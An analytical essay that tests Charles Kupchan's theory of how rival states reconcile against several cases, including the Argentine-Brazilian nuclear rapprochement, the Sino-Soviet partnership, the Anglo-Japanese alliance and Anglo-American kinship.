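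Other research supports Weeks but does not close this gap. Goldfien cites work by Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez, among others, finding that dictators who answer to an elite tend to be less prone to conflict abroad than those who answer to nobody. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, finds that two party-dominated regimes come into conflict about as often as two democracies do. But a low rate of conflict is only indirect evidence of kept promises, since two states with no quarrel have little to promise each other. Goldfien doubts that accountability to an elite can replace accountability to voters in ending a rivalry. A politburo usually knows as much about the enemy as its leader does, so a hawkish leader has no special power to convince it.

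Autocrats with weak checks at home can also look for constraints abroad. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation*, finds that autocracies start fewer military disputes as they become more central to the network of trade agreements. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018), in *Cooperative Autocracies*, find that treaties in which governments promise not to seize foreign investments improve the investment climate more in autocracies than in democracies and do more to keep autocrats in office. Outside commitments seem to be most valuable to governments whose own institutions reassure foreigners least. This evidence concerns commerce, where a broken promise can lose a country money but does not threaten its survival.

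Kupchan uses Weeks to explain why autocracies can be reliable partners, and he cites Brazil and Argentina as a case in which audience costs contributed to peace between military dictatorships. Yet he also lists Brazil in 1979 among states without institutionalized restraint. If fellow generals count as a check, Brazil is not an outlier, but nearly every dictatorship not run by one man also meets the condition. If they don't count, the condition is clearer but doesn't explain Brazil's behavior.

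### Argentina and Brazil, 1979–1994

Argentina and Brazil offer an unusually good test because both were under military rule when their reconciliation began and under civilian rule when it was completed. They had competed for influence in South America since independence. From the 1950s each developed nuclear technology and tried to keep up with the other, and in the 1970s they quarrelled over the Paraná River, where Brazil was building the Itaipu dam upstream of Argentina. The main dates come from *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales 1995), an account by a career Argentine ambassador, and the dates of the presidents' visits come from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015).

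| Date | Governments | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Military | The two states settle the dispute over the Paraná |
| 17 May 1980 | Military | Presidents Videla and Figueiredo sign an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy |
| November 1985 | Civilian | Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney issue a joint nuclear declaration at Foz do Iguaçu and create a working group under the foreign ministries |
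| July 1987 to November 1988 | Civilian | The presidents visit nuclear sites in each other's countries, including both enrichment plants |
| 28 November 1990 | Civilian | Presidents Menem and Collor agree on a common system to account for and control all nuclear material |
| 18 July 1991 | Civilian | A treaty bans nuclear weapons and "peaceful" nuclear explosions and formally establishes a joint inspection agency, ABACC |
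| 13 December 1991 | Civilian | Both states and ABACC sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| 1994 | Civilian | Both states complete their accession to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America |

Spektor, who worked from declassified papers and interviews, concludes that cooperation and greater openness began under the generals, before civilian rule. Both countries' armed forces wanted to protect their nuclear programmes from American pressure, especially under President Carter, and saw that they could resist it better together. To work together, they had to settle the river dispute.

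How much the generals gave up depends on how dangerous the nuclear competition had been. Kupchan is among those who see a security dilemma, in which each country developed nuclear technology partly as insurance against the other. Spektor disagrees. He writes that the two militaries drew up contingency plans for war, but that nobody on either side seems to have feared a bomb enough to create a strong incentive for rivalry. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) reached a similar conclusion, that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. If so, the generals gave up little in the 1980 agreement, and it is weak evidence that unchecked rulers will make risky sacrifices for peace. The river settlement is better evidence, since that dispute had caused resentment.

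After 1980 the process stalled. Both governments were preoccupied with economic trouble and the coming handover to civilian rule, and in 1982 Argentina fought Britain over the Falkland Islands. The nuclear ambiguity remained at first under civilian rule. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* notes that both countries kept open the option of "peaceful" nuclear devices and had sensitive facilities outside international safeguards.

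The civilian presidents' main contribution was to open these facilities to each other. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had never opened to the public, and in April 1988 Sarney showed Alfonsín Brazil's plant at Iperó. Spektor reports that the 1987 visit also asserted presidential control over the two programmes against the objections of some military officials. That is probably the best evidence that democratization mattered, because those officials would have had more say under a military government. Carasales also credits the decision to put the foreign ministries in charge, though he was a diplomat and so had reason to favour it.

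Democracy brought less transparency than Kupchan's theory suggests. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret "parallel programme", and news of a nuclear test facility at Cachimbo came out in late 1986 and early 1987. Sarney's civilian government denied that the facility existed, and official denials continued until 1990. Argentina knew about it and decided not to let it disrupt the reconciliation. According to Spektor, the Argentines understood that the programme consisted of small laboratories and came more from Brazil's armed services competing for money than from any grand plan. Scientists from the two countries had trained together in Europe and the United States and kept in touch. Argentina's confidence seems to have rested more on these contacts than on Brazil's parliament or press.

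The dates also fit poorly with Weeks's argument. When Alfonsín and Sarney met in November 1985, Argentina had been under civilian rule for less than two years and Brazil for eight months. By her criteria, foreigners could not yet tell whether the new rules would hold, so the two presidents' promises should have carried little weight. Perhaps that is why they relied so heavily on visits. A president who tours an enrichment plant can see what is in it without knowing whether a coup will remove his host.

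Another explanation is personal trust between the presidents. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* treats the case as evidence that leaders can build such trust by meeting face to face. This trust may have helped, but it cannot explain why the process sped up after both presidents left office. Carlos Menem took over in Argentina in 1989 and Fernando Collor in Brazil in 1990, and within two years they had turned declarations into binding treaties. By contrast, an earlier attempt by civilian presidents around 1960 had lapsed when weak governments fell.

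The effect of democracy is hard to separate from everything else that changed in those years. Both countries had collapsing finances and wanted foreign investment, which their nuclear programmes discouraged. A military government under the same pressure might have accepted inspections too. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that generals could begin the reconciliation, while civilians extended it to places that some officers wanted to keep closed and gave it a legal form that outlasted the presidents who negotiated it.

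### Self-binding and co-binding

Kupchan distinguishes two ways states restrain themselves once they have begun to reconcile. In self-binding, each state regularly withholds power it could use, for example by pulling troops back or lowering trade barriers. In co-binding, they tie themselves to each other through pacts with common rules, such as deciding by consensus or following a fixed procedure for settling disputes. Rapprochement needs only self-binding, whereas security communities and unions need both.

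The idea owes much to John Ikenberry, who studies how the winners of major wars build a lasting order. In his account, a dominant state gives up some of what it could take now so that weaker states will accept an arrangement that serves the dominant state for longer. The weaker states agree because they rarely get the chance to limit a stronger one. Kupchan accepts that both sides act from calculation, but thinks that after enough rounds of restraint each side also changes its mind about what kind of state the other is.

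In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, Goddard asked whether self-binding and co-binding are two aspects of the same process or separate processes that lead to very different kinds of peace. She described the restraint behind rapprochement as a matter of domestic institutions. Kupchan defines self-binding slightly differently, but her question does not depend on that difference.

Argentina and Brazil practised both voluntary and legally binding restraint, so their case can help answer the question. Carasales points out that until 1989 none of their joint documents contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding". Each country told the other about its success in enriching uranium before announcing it publicly, and each opened its plants when its president chose to. Either could have stopped at any time without breaking a treaty. From 1991 they had legal obligations and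 a joint agency to verify compliance, and a government that shut out the inspectors would have openly breached those obligations.

By Carasales's account, the Argentine and Brazilian governments were fairly satisfied with their informal arrangement, but by 1990 they had concluded that other countries would not be satisfied without formal verification. Self-binding had eased their own worries, and they added co-binding to reassure outsiders. The trust built by earlier visits surely made inspections easier to accept, but it did not create the demand for them. This supports Goddard's suspicion that self-binding and co-binding are separate processes. It also fits poorly with Kupchan's scheme, which classes Argentina and Brazil as a rapprochement, the one depth of peace that is supposed not to need co-binding.

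### When voters change the government

Elections may also make a democracy's promises less reliable. Audience costs fall on the leader who made the promise. A successor who campaigned against it faces no such costs for breaking it and may gain votes. McGillivray and Smith (2000) observe that cooperation can resume after a change of leader. This helps when the previous leader cheated, but a change of leader could just as easily end a promise.

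The risk that an election will end an agreement adds up quickly. Suppose an opposition party hostile to the agreement has a one-in-three chance of winning each election and would withdraw if it won. The agreement has a two-in-three chance of surviving one election, but only about a 30 per cent chance of surviving three. A dictator who favoured the agreement and stayed in power for the same period would keep it, although nobody at home could stop him from withdrawing if he changed his mind.

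Kupchan acknowledges a related danger in countries that are still becoming democratic, where competition for votes can encourage nationalism and weaken restraint abroad. For established democracies, he responds that a peace with deep roots in society will outlast any one government. But those roots develop mainly in the third phase, so the first promises have to last without them.

Legislatures can secure a promise earlier, though they also make it harder to give. Argentina and Brazil concluded a treaty of integration in November 1988, and every party in Argentina's Congress supported ratifying it. Menem, whose party had been in opposition under Alfonsín, took office in July 1989 and strengthened the nuclear agreements. A rival deciding how far to rely on Argentina's word would have learned more from that vote than from the fact that Argentina held elections.

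## Compatible social orders: who gains and who loses from closer ties

A legislature's vote on closer ties with a former enemy depends partly on whom those ties would hurt. Kupchan's second condition, compatible social orders, concerns the powerful people who might lose from them. In his account, a country's social order has three dimensions: which classes hold political power, which ethnic, racial and religious groups hold it, and what principles govern production and trade.

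Two places can share a regime type and still differ in social order. Before 1861 the American North and South shared a constitution and a Congress, but slave-owning planters dominated the South while industry grew in the North. Similar social orders can also exist under different regime types, as in the Concert of Europe, where aristocrats dominated all five powers.

Social order also differs from ideology, a set of beliefs about how to run a society. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and China both professed Marxism-Leninism, but the Soviet Union was industrializing and most Chinese were peasants. Kupchan does not always distinguish the two. He blames the Sino-Soviet break partly on the conflicting demands of an industrial and an agrarian society and partly on ideological clashes, which could also have occurred between countries with identical economies.

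### How the losers block integration

Compatible social orders start to matter in Kupchan's third phase, when the dominant groups in each country have to deal with the other country's goods, firms and ideas. Groups that benefit from these ties support the peace, while those that stand to lose income or power try to stop it.

Suppose landowners control the parliament of country A, which bans foreign grain. They sell 100 tons a year at 10 crowns a ton. Farmers in country B grow grain more cheaply, and free trade would lower the price in A to 7 crowns. The landowners would lose up to 300 crowns a year. Grain buyers would gain at least 300, so A as a whole would be no poorer, but the landowners would use their votes to defeat a trade treaty. They might also fear for their privileges if B has no aristocracy and A's peasants can visit and see how people live there. Kupchan expects similar trouble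 between capitalist and socialist countries, and between open and closed economies.

These obstacles don't prevent the first concessions. A's landowners lose nothing when the army blows up a fortress on the border. But the obstacles grow as integration proceeds. If the dominant groups halt integration, Kupchan expects it to resume only after the two societies have become more alike. Rivals who want only a narrow agreement, with little contact between their societies, may never reach the stage at which he expects trouble.

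The grain example also shows that "compatible" can mean either that two social orders are similar or that they are good for each other's elites. Kupchan shifts between these meanings in his theory. He writes that integration benefits the dominant groups when two social orders are similar. But if landowners ruled B too, the two orders would be very similar, and A's landowners would still lose their 300 crowns. In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, Greg Anderson asked what mechanisms lie behind societal integration and how anyone would recognize them.

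### The Sino-Soviet partnership, 1949–1960

The partnership between China and the Soviet Union is one of Kupchan's two failed rapprochements. Chinese Communist forces took Beijing in January 1949, and the two governments signed a treaty in February 1950. *The Making and The Contradictions of the Sino–Soviet Partnership, 1949–1950* (Nuland, 2026) describes Soviet help with China's foreign relations, borderlands and economic development, but also limits and misalignments from the start. The treaty promised mutual support against attack without specifying what kind. In *Roundtable IX 25* (Xia, Mastny and colleagues, 2008), a set of reviews of Lorenz Lüthi's history *The Sino-Soviet Split*, Vojtech Mastny groups the treaty with China's earlier "unequal treaties" and notes that Stalin refused to provide air cover for an invasion of Taiwan.

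China and the Soviet Union nevertheless integrated extensively. Soviet experts worked throughout China, and the first Chinese five-year plan followed the Soviet model, in which a vast bureaucracy ran the economy. The Soviet Union even shared nuclear technology. Shen and Xia argue in *Between aid and restriction* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to help China develop nuclear energy only because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a struggle at home. In return, China publicly backed the Soviet position on disarmament, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. In 1957 Khrushchev also promised to deliver a prototype atomic bomb.

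Sino-Soviet economic ties were still growing in 1958. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* records that Soviet aid helped set up factories for antibiotics and radio equipment between April and June, and that Moscow ratified a treaty on trade and navigation in July.

By then the two parties had been quarrelling for two years. In 1956 Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech, which Mao called a surprise attack. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a mass campaign to collectivize farming and industrialize rapidly. It led to a famine that killed around 20 million people. Also in 1958, without telling Moscow, he began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, which set off a crisis with the United States. Shen and Xia find that the crisis unnerved the Soviet leaders and that in June 1959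 it led Khrushchev to withdraw the promise of an atomic bomb.

On 18 July 1960 Moscow announced that it was recalling its experts. In its note to the Chinese government, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) cited disrespectful behaviour and Chinese dissatisfaction with the experts. Khrushchev (1960) wrote in a letter of the same date that the experts were leaving "in accordance with their own wish". Shen and Xia report that by August Moscow had ordered home all the specialists working on China's nuclear weapons.

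Kupchan gets the timing roughly right. China and the Soviet Union became partners despite their differences, and the worst trouble came after years of close contact. According to Priscilla Roberts in *Perspectives on The Sino-Soviet Split* (Roberts, Levine and colleagues, 2010), President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, believed that forcing China into a close association with Moscow would eventually produce friction.

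Yafeng Xia, who edited the 2008 reviews, gives an explanation close to Kupchan's. Soviet leaders had lived through the disasters of collectivization and had begun to think there might be several roads to socialism, including some that borrowed from capitalism. The Chinese party had only just brought the economy under public ownership and wanted to catch up quickly. Xia thinks this gap of thirty or forty years between the two revolutions made disagreement inevitable.

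Kupchan's mechanism is harder to find in the evidence, because it is unclear which dominant group in China stood to lose from closer ties. The Communists had already taken the landlords' land. Peasants bore much of the burden of rapid industrialization but had no power to block anything. The officials who ran the planned economy presumably gained from Soviet help. Mao was the main opponent of closer ties, and historians disagree about his reasons.

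Lüthi puts ideology first. He finds that Mao and Khrushchev disagreed about economic development, Stalin's legacy and peaceful coexistence with the United States. The dispute over development had roots in China's agrarian economy. Under the Soviet-style plan, farm output failed to keep up with industry, and Mao responded by imitating Stalin's forced collectivization just as Khrushchev was condemning Stalin's excesses. Social order mattered because it influenced Mao's choice of policy, but no class or economic group had to defend its income.

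Roberts doubts that ideology came first. She points out that, by Lüthi's own account, Mao began reading Marx and Stalin on economics only in October 1958, after the Great Leap had started. He may therefore have used Stalin's example to justify a decision he had already made. She thinks Mao's determination to stay in power caused the split. Khrushchev's attack on the cult of Stalin threatened Mao's own cult, and in 1956 the Chinese party dropped "Mao Zedong thought" from its constitution. She considers Soviet policy largely reactive, and notes that Moscow sent substantial food aid in 1961 and 1962, after it had recalled its experts.

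Sergey Radchenko, another reviewer in Xia and colleagues, argues that China and the Soviet Union were competing for leadership of the communist world and that the Chinese resented being the junior partner. He points out that Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping retreated from Mao's economic policies after the Great Leap failed but still followed his hard line on Moscow. Relations did not improve when Mao died in 1976 and recovered only in the mid-1980s, when China could deal with Moscow as an equal.

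The timing of the quarrel fits Roberts's account. The two parties observed a truce after the Great Leap collapsed and Mao stepped back, and relations worsened again when he made his political comeback in 1962. But the quarrel outlasted Mao, which suggests he was not the whole problem. Perhaps his struggle to keep power explains when the quarrel flared up, and China's resentment of its inferior position explains why it lasted. Neither explanation depends on one country being industrial and the other agrarian.

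Strategy towards Washington mattered too. Douglas Selvage, also writing in the 2008 reviews, thinks Mao was right to suspect a connection between the loss of the bomb and Khrushchev's pursuit of arms control with the United States. This complicates Kupchan's claim that the partnership broke down first over ideology and later over security. The quarrel about Stalin did come before the Taiwan crisis, but Khrushchev promised the bomb after it began, so the quarrel had not yet broken the partnership. By the time he recalled the experts, the two governments already disagreed about nuclear weapons and the risk of war. Security alone does not explain the break either. Lüthi observes that, on Stephen Walt's theory of alliances, China and the Soviet Union should have stayed together, because both were still weaker than the United States.

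The recall of the experts is the episode that best fits the idea that contact itself causes trouble. Selvage reports that Khrushchev brought Soviet military specialists home because Chinese officials had been pressing them to accept Beijing's ideological line. But Moscow was reacting to these political arguments, and no Soviet economic group was trying to protect itself from Chinese competition.

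### Egypt and Syria, the American states, and Germany

Kupchan's mechanism is much easier to see in the United Arab Republic, the union that Egypt and Syria formed in 1958, because we know who lost, what they lost and how they responded. He attributes the union's failure to differences in social order and disputes over tariffs and trade. Egypt alienated every elite group in Syria. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, extended land reform to Syria and, in July 1961, nationalized banks and large firms. The elites backed a military coup that ended the union in September. But Syrians had also lost control of their government to Cairo, and they might have rebelled against that even if the two societies had been alike.

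In the United States, a rough political balance between North and South contained their differences over slavery and industry for decades. Westward expansion and the North's faster growth in population and wealth then upset the balance, and civil war followed. Kupchan uses the war to show the danger of incompatible social orders. Yet he also counts the union of 1789 as a success, and it held for more than seventy years with slavery in the South. Either the two orders were compatible in 1789 and diverged later, or compatibility is not a necessary condition. Kupchan's account of the balance suggests that incompatible societies can live together as long as neither can impose its way of life on the other.

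Germany is Kupchan's example of convergence. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the interests of the more commercial north and the more agrarian south diverged, which held back integration. As commerce spread south, the elites' interests converged, which helped make unification possible in 1871. Cause and effect are hard to tell apart, because Bavaria and Württemberg had joined Prussia's customs union in 1834, and trade within the union may itself have made the south more commercial. Shared commercial interests also did not guarantee political alignment, since both states fought on Austria's side against Prussia in 1866, after three decades in the customs union.

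### Rock and Haas on what has to match

Stephen Rock, whose 1989 book on great-power rapprochement Kupchan summarizes, thinks great powers reconcile more easily when their economies differ. A country that exports raw materials and a country that exports manufactured goods each have something the other wants, whereas two manufacturing countries compete for the same customers. By the same logic, Rock expects a naval power and a land power to get on better than two land powers. But he thinks the two countries' political systems and ideologies have to be similar, because political differences keep them suspicious of each other.

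Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* that leaders judge which states threaten them largely by ideological distance, or how far another government's beliefs are from their own. The threat can be to a leader's own position as well as to the country. A king may fear a neighbouring republic with a weak army if its example encourages republicans at home. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) adds that the effect of ideological distance depends on how vulnerable a regime is to ideological change at home and on the nature of the ideological differences. Some ideological enemies can therefore ally against a common danger.

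The three theories disagree most clearly about pairs of states that match in some ways and differ in others.

| Pair of states | Kupchan | Rock | Haas |
|---|---|---|---|
| An industrial and an agrarian country with similar governments and beliefs | Early progress, then resistance from threatened groups | Good prospects, because trade benefits both | Good prospects, because neither government fears subversion |
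| Two manufacturing countries with similar governments and beliefs | Good prospects | Commercial rivalry | Good prospects |
| An absolute and a constitutional monarchy, both under aristocratic rule | Good prospects while aristocrats dominate both | Poor prospects, because the political systems differ | Suspicion, especially if the absolute monarch fears revolution |
| A communist and a capitalist country with little contact | Early restraint is possible, with trouble if ties deepen | Poor prospects | Suspicion from the start, less if both regimes are secure at home |

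Rock's theory gives a mixed forecast for China and the Soviet Union. They had complementary economies and, at first, similar politics, but they were also land powers with a long common border. Haas's theory explains the timing better than either of the others. China was an agrarian country throughout the 1950s, so its economy alone cannot explain why the partnership worked in 1950 and failed in 1960. But the two parties' beliefs diverged over that period as Khrushchev turned against Stalin and Mao became more radical. Haas's emphasis on leaders' fears for their own position also fits Mao's reaction to Khrushchev's secret speech.

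Radchenko's argument is also a problem for Haas. If Mao used ideology as a weapon in a contest for leadership, the growing ideological distance resulted from the rivalry and cannot have been its original cause. Radchenko thinks no one can establish where Mao's sincere beliefs ended and his calculation began, and that even Mao's close associates could not tell.

Haas and Kupchan also disagree about whether trouble depends on contact between countries. Kupchan expects resistance to grow with contact. In Haas's theory, leaders can feel threatened by a revolution in a country they hardly trade with, because news of its success can cross a closed border. Kupchan's theory is therefore more encouraging for a government that wants a narrow agreement with an ideological rival.

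### Can compatibility be measured in advance?

A researcher could in principle measure Kupchan's three dimensions by counting the aristocrats in a cabinet, comparing the ethnic make-up of the officer corps with that of the population, and looking up tariffs and the share of workers in farming. But his theory has no rule for combining these measures or for deciding how large a difference makes two orders incompatible. A researcher who already knows the outcome can therefore choose which dimension counts, just as with kinship. Seva Gunitsky noticed that Kupchan himself describes the members of the Concert as having "diverse social orders", although his theory explains their peace by the aristocratic rule they shared.

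An observer in 1950 could have classed the social orders of China and the Soviet Union as compatible or incompatible. Both had one-party governments that had dispossessed the landlords and intended to plan the economy, but the Soviet Union was far more industrial. Mastny opens his review by asking how nations so different could come so close, and then, "How could regimes so similar fall out so badly?" Kupchan's theory attributes the split to the differences, but he could have used the similarities to explain the partnership if it had lasted.

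A further difficulty is that the dimension of ethnic and religious power overlaps with Kupchan's third condition, cultural commonality, so two researchers could easily classify the same dispute under different conditions. He says that Singapore's expulsion from Malaysia in 1965 looked like a result of cultural difference but was ultimately about the balance of power between Chinese and Malays, and so about social order. Kupchan admits that the pathways are often intertwined.

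If "compatible" means "similar", researchers can set a threshold for similarity in advance and test Kupchan's claim, but similar elites sometimes have good reason to fear each other's exports. If it means that integration benefits the dominant groups in both countries, the mechanism makes more sense, but the claim becomes circular whenever the only evidence that a group was losing is that it resisted. To avoid this, a researcher would have to list the groups in each country able to block a particular proposal, such as a customs union, and estimate what each would gain or lose before any of them acted. Kupchan would be wrong if the expected losers regularly accepted the arrangement, or if the expected winners brought it down.

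The United Arab Republic suggests how hard such forecasts would be. In January 1958 a group of Syrian army officers flew to Cairo to ask Nasser for a union, so a researcher at the time would probably have counted the army among the winners, but Syrian officers later led the coup that ended the union.

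## Shared identity and cultural commonality

Kupchan considers cultural commonality necessary for stable peace but not sufficient. He uses "culture" to mean a set of practices, meanings and symbols, and two peoples have cultural commonality when they see enough of these in each other to feel some kinship. Egypt and Syria shared a language, a majority religion and a popular ideal of Arab unity, yet their union lasted less than four years.

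A shared identity is a sense of belonging to one group, and it partly results from reconciliation. It builds on cultural commonality, which exists before reconciliation begins. Even a rapprochement, which leaves the two countries' identities separate, makes them compatible, so patriots in one country no longer have to define their nation against the other.

Cultural commonality matters at both the start and the end of the process. Kupchan compares choosing which enemy to approach to social selection, in which similarity gives both sides a first hint that they might get along. He thinks that when politicians and writers later look for a story of friendship, their choice depends on which stories are available. In 1898, for example, a British editor could call the Americans cousins and expect readers to know what he meant.

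Kupchan gives language much less weight than ethnicity, race or religion. In his 2010 talk, he pointed out that the Swiss fought over religion and over the interests of town and country, but not over whether people spoke French, German or Romansh.

Kupchan explains why likeness matters by borrowing a distinction from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. In a village where every family farms the same crops and attends the same church, people stick together because they are alike, which Durkheim called mechanical solidarity. The bakers, builders and doctors of a town stick together because they need each other's work, which he called organic solidarity. Durkheim thought the second kind grows out of the first, since people have to come together before they can divide up the work. Kupchan compares a new peace between states to the village. On this view, trade strengthens the bond only where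 some affinity already exists, which fits his finding that commerce does not bring enemies together. The analogy is loose, however, since governments in Kupchan's own first phase begin to cooperate because they are short of ships or money, not because their peoples are alike.

### How far identities can change

Kupchan accepts that people make and remake their identities. In the nineteenth century Norwegians defined themselves mainly against Sweden, and now both peoples think of themselves as Nordic. French and German leaders persuaded their publics, with difficulty, that they had a common heritage. People can also lose a common identity, as Yugoslavs did in the 1990s. According to a review of Kupchan's book in The Christian Century, Germans once thought their poetic and communal culture made friendship with the rationalistic, individualistic English-speaking countries impossible.

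But Kupchan also thinks there are limits, which he takes from the philosopher Ernest Gellner. When people move to cities and change jobs, most of their old differences spread evenly through the population. Gellner called a trait "entropy-resistant" if it tends not to, so that the people who have it remain a recognisable group. Kupchan concludes that the French could learn to see Germans as kin but would find it far harder to see Turks that way. He adds that the United States built a security community with Canada faster and more fully than with Mexico, and attributes much of the difference to ethnicity. Mexico was also much poorer, and had lost about half its territory to the United States in the 1840s.

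Gellner's idea does not transfer easily to relations between states. He asked whether a group blends into a single society, but the French and the Turks mostly live in separate societies. Kupchan also does not say how to recognise a resistant trait in advance. An observer in 1712, when Swiss Protestants and Catholics were fighting another civil war, might reasonably have concluded that religion would always divide them.

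Kupchan agrees with Samuel Huntington that the boundaries between civilizations matter, but denies that different civilizations are bound to clash. Huntington, an American political scientist, argued in *The Clash of Civilizations* that the main conflicts after the Cold War would follow those boundaries. Kupchan claims only that culturally similar peoples are better placed to make a lasting peace. His claim would still hold if two culturally distant states traded and left each other alone for a century.

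Kupchan's advice is close to what Huntington might have written. He suggests that Turkey's natural partners may be its neighbours in the Middle East rather than the European Union, and that China and Japan may be a better foundation for an East Asian security community than the United States. His claim about culture is stronger in the book than in the talk. In the talk he said that similar cultures "find it easier to get to yes", but in the book he calls commonality necessary, which would leave culturally distant rivals no route to stable peace.

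The peace between the United States and Japan since 1945 is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that stable peace depends on cultural commonality. Neither country plans for war against the other, and American governments have urged Japan to spend more on defence, so the relationship shows several of Kupchan's signs of stable peace. Kupchan leaves this case out because it followed defeat and occupation, which is a fair reason not to use it as a model for reconciliation by consent. But the occupation did not give Americans and Japanese a common ethnicity, race or religion, and the peace has outlasted it by more than seventy years. This leaves Kupchan with the narrower claim that enemies need commonality to become friends without conquest.

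### Britain and Japan, 1902–1923

Kupchan's main evidence that cultural distance can end a friendship is the alliance Britain and Japan signed in 1902. The two had been wary of each other for half a century, but both feared Russia. Britain feared for India and its interests in China, and Japan feared for Korea. They renewed the alliance in 1905 and 1911. In December 1921 they agreed to replace it with a looser treaty that included the United States and France, and the alliance formally ended in 1923.

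The Anglo-Japanese alliance is an attractive comparison with the Anglo-American rapprochement because Britain, under the same strategic pressure, approached both Japan and the United States within a few years, and only its friendship with the United States lasted. Kupchan gives race as one of the reasons. The British, he said in the talk, "never felt comfortable with the Japanese" as they did with the Americans. *The Color of Threat* (Búzás 2013) develops this idea into a theory that racial difference makes another state look more threatening, racial similarity makes it look less so, and these perceptions then make cooperation harder or easier. Búzás draws on archives and histories of the alliance to support the theory.

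The rival explanation is that Britain ended its alliance with Japan because the United States insisted. *An Impossible Position*, Marlisha Cordell's essay for the North American Conference on British Studies, supports this explanation with British diplomatic documents. In February 1920 the War Office advised that "the importance of not antagonising America must be the dominating factor" in any decision about renewal. Britain owed the United States large war debts and was too weak to fight again. According to Cordell, British leaders still valued the alliance in June 1921, partly because they thought it restrained Japanese expansion. They ended it only after the Americans had made clear that they would object to any special partnership between Britain and Japan.

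These documents are hard to reconcile with the first step of Búzás's theory, that racial similarity makes a state look less threatening. Cordell finds that British officials considered the United States a pressing threat and Japan a possible future one, although the theory implies they should have worried more about Japan. They described the Americans as unreliable, temperamental and arrogant.

Pressure also came from the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire, but they disagreed with each other. *Empire Ascendant*, Cees Heere's history of the British world and the rise of Japan, describes how the settler colonies shut out Japanese migrants and pressed London to treat the empire as a white one. At the Imperial Conference of 1921, however, the Australian prime minister, Billy Hughes, wanted to renew the alliance with Japan. Hughes firmly defended the White Australia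 policy and had fought Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause at the Paris peace conference two years earlier, but Australia's racial fears also gave it a reason to keep Japan as an ally. Arthur Meighen of Canada was the main opponent of renewal, largely because Canada bordered the United States and he was concerned about relations with it.

Race may still have influenced the outcome through Washington. *Race and International Politics*, a dissertation on racial prejudice and threat perception, argues that prejudice exaggerated American fears of Japan and that Britain then cooperated in ending the alliance. This would reconcile the two explanations, but it would not support Kupchan's, because his condition concerns kinship between the two partners and the decisive prejudice here was a third country's. Without American objections, Britain might have kept Japan as an ally despite their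 cultural distance.

The case also may not belong in Kupchan's study. He excludes short-lived alliances against a particular threat, and this one depended heavily on the threat from Russia. By 1921, revolution and civil war had exhausted Russia, which can explain why the alliance ended without reference to culture.

### Was Anglo-Saxon kinship only decoration?

Stacie Goddard doubts that kinship mattered much even in the successful friendship between Britain and the United States. In the roundtable on Kupchan's book, she called the language of kinship "a decorative sprinkling" on a decision Britain had made for strategic reasons, though she granted that it may have helped persuade the British public to accept the retreat from the Americas.

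The timing mostly supports her. The Admiralty's shortage of ships explains why Britain gave way in 1896, and most of the talk of the two nations as cousins came later. Richard Olney, who as secretary of state had pressed the American case against Britain in the Venezuelan dispute, was calling Britain America's "best friend" by 1898. The two countries' shared ancestry had not changed in those three years, so it cannot by itself explain the shift. Kinship was also a poor guide to Britain's choice of allies. In 1899 the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, publicly proposed an alliance with Germany and the United States on the ground that the Teutonic and Anglo-Saxon races belonged together. No such alliance followed, and in 1902 Britain allied with Japan.

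Governments could also change how a partner was seen when they needed to. In *Selective Racism, the Daily Mail, and the Anglo-Japanese Alliance*, Ding (2026) studies how one of Britain's most popular newspapers prepared its readers for the alliance with Japan. Its assistant editor, Herbert Wrigley Wilson, defended the Japanese in racial terms while the paper published intensely racist attacks on the Boers of South Africa and on Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe. Ding concludes that the paper put the empire's needs ahead of prejudice. Kowner, in *'Lighter than Yellow, but not Enough'*, finds that Western writing on the Japanese "race" in the half-century to 1904 likewise largely followed the political and moral attitudes of the day. If strategy can determine who counts as similar, a later feeling of similarity is weak evidence that culture caused the friendship.

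Some historians nevertheless give kinship a larger part. Henry Jackson Society's *Safe Passage*, the transcript of a talk on the transition from British to American dominance, traces a sense of sameness back to the 1870s, when Britain was becoming more democratic and the United States had begun to think of itself in imperial terms. It says this feeling gave both governments room to compromise in a crisis. The feeling rested at least partly on political resemblance, not only on ancestry. A talk advertised in Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Imperial Crossroads* argues instead that the special relationship built on Anglo-Saxon heritage is a myth that hides a long struggle between the two powers in the Far East. *Atlantic Allies and Pacific Rivals* recounts that Woodrow Wilson, on a visit to Buckingham Palace, also rejected the words "cousins" and "Anglo-Saxons", and said that common ideals and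 interests would have to hold the two countries together.

Goddard seems right about the decision of 1896, but the point she concedes matters more than she allows. A story that presents a retreat as a favour to a relative could help the retreat survive attacks from hard-liners at home, even if the story had nothing to do with the original decision. The campaign for Japan suggests that the story need not be about common ancestry.

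### When identity has effects of its own

The Suez crisis of 1956 offers a better test, because by then the Anglo-American friendship was old and the two governments' interests had sharply diverged. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the invasion and withheld financial support for the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Janice Bially Mattern, whose study Kupchan cites, argues that the friendship survived because officials on both sides held each other to the story of the special relationship. They did this through what she calls "representational force", the use of language to pressure another government by threatening its picture of itself. If Britain's standing as a country depends on being America's closest friend, an accusation that it has stopped behaving like one can put pressure on it without any military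 or economic threat.

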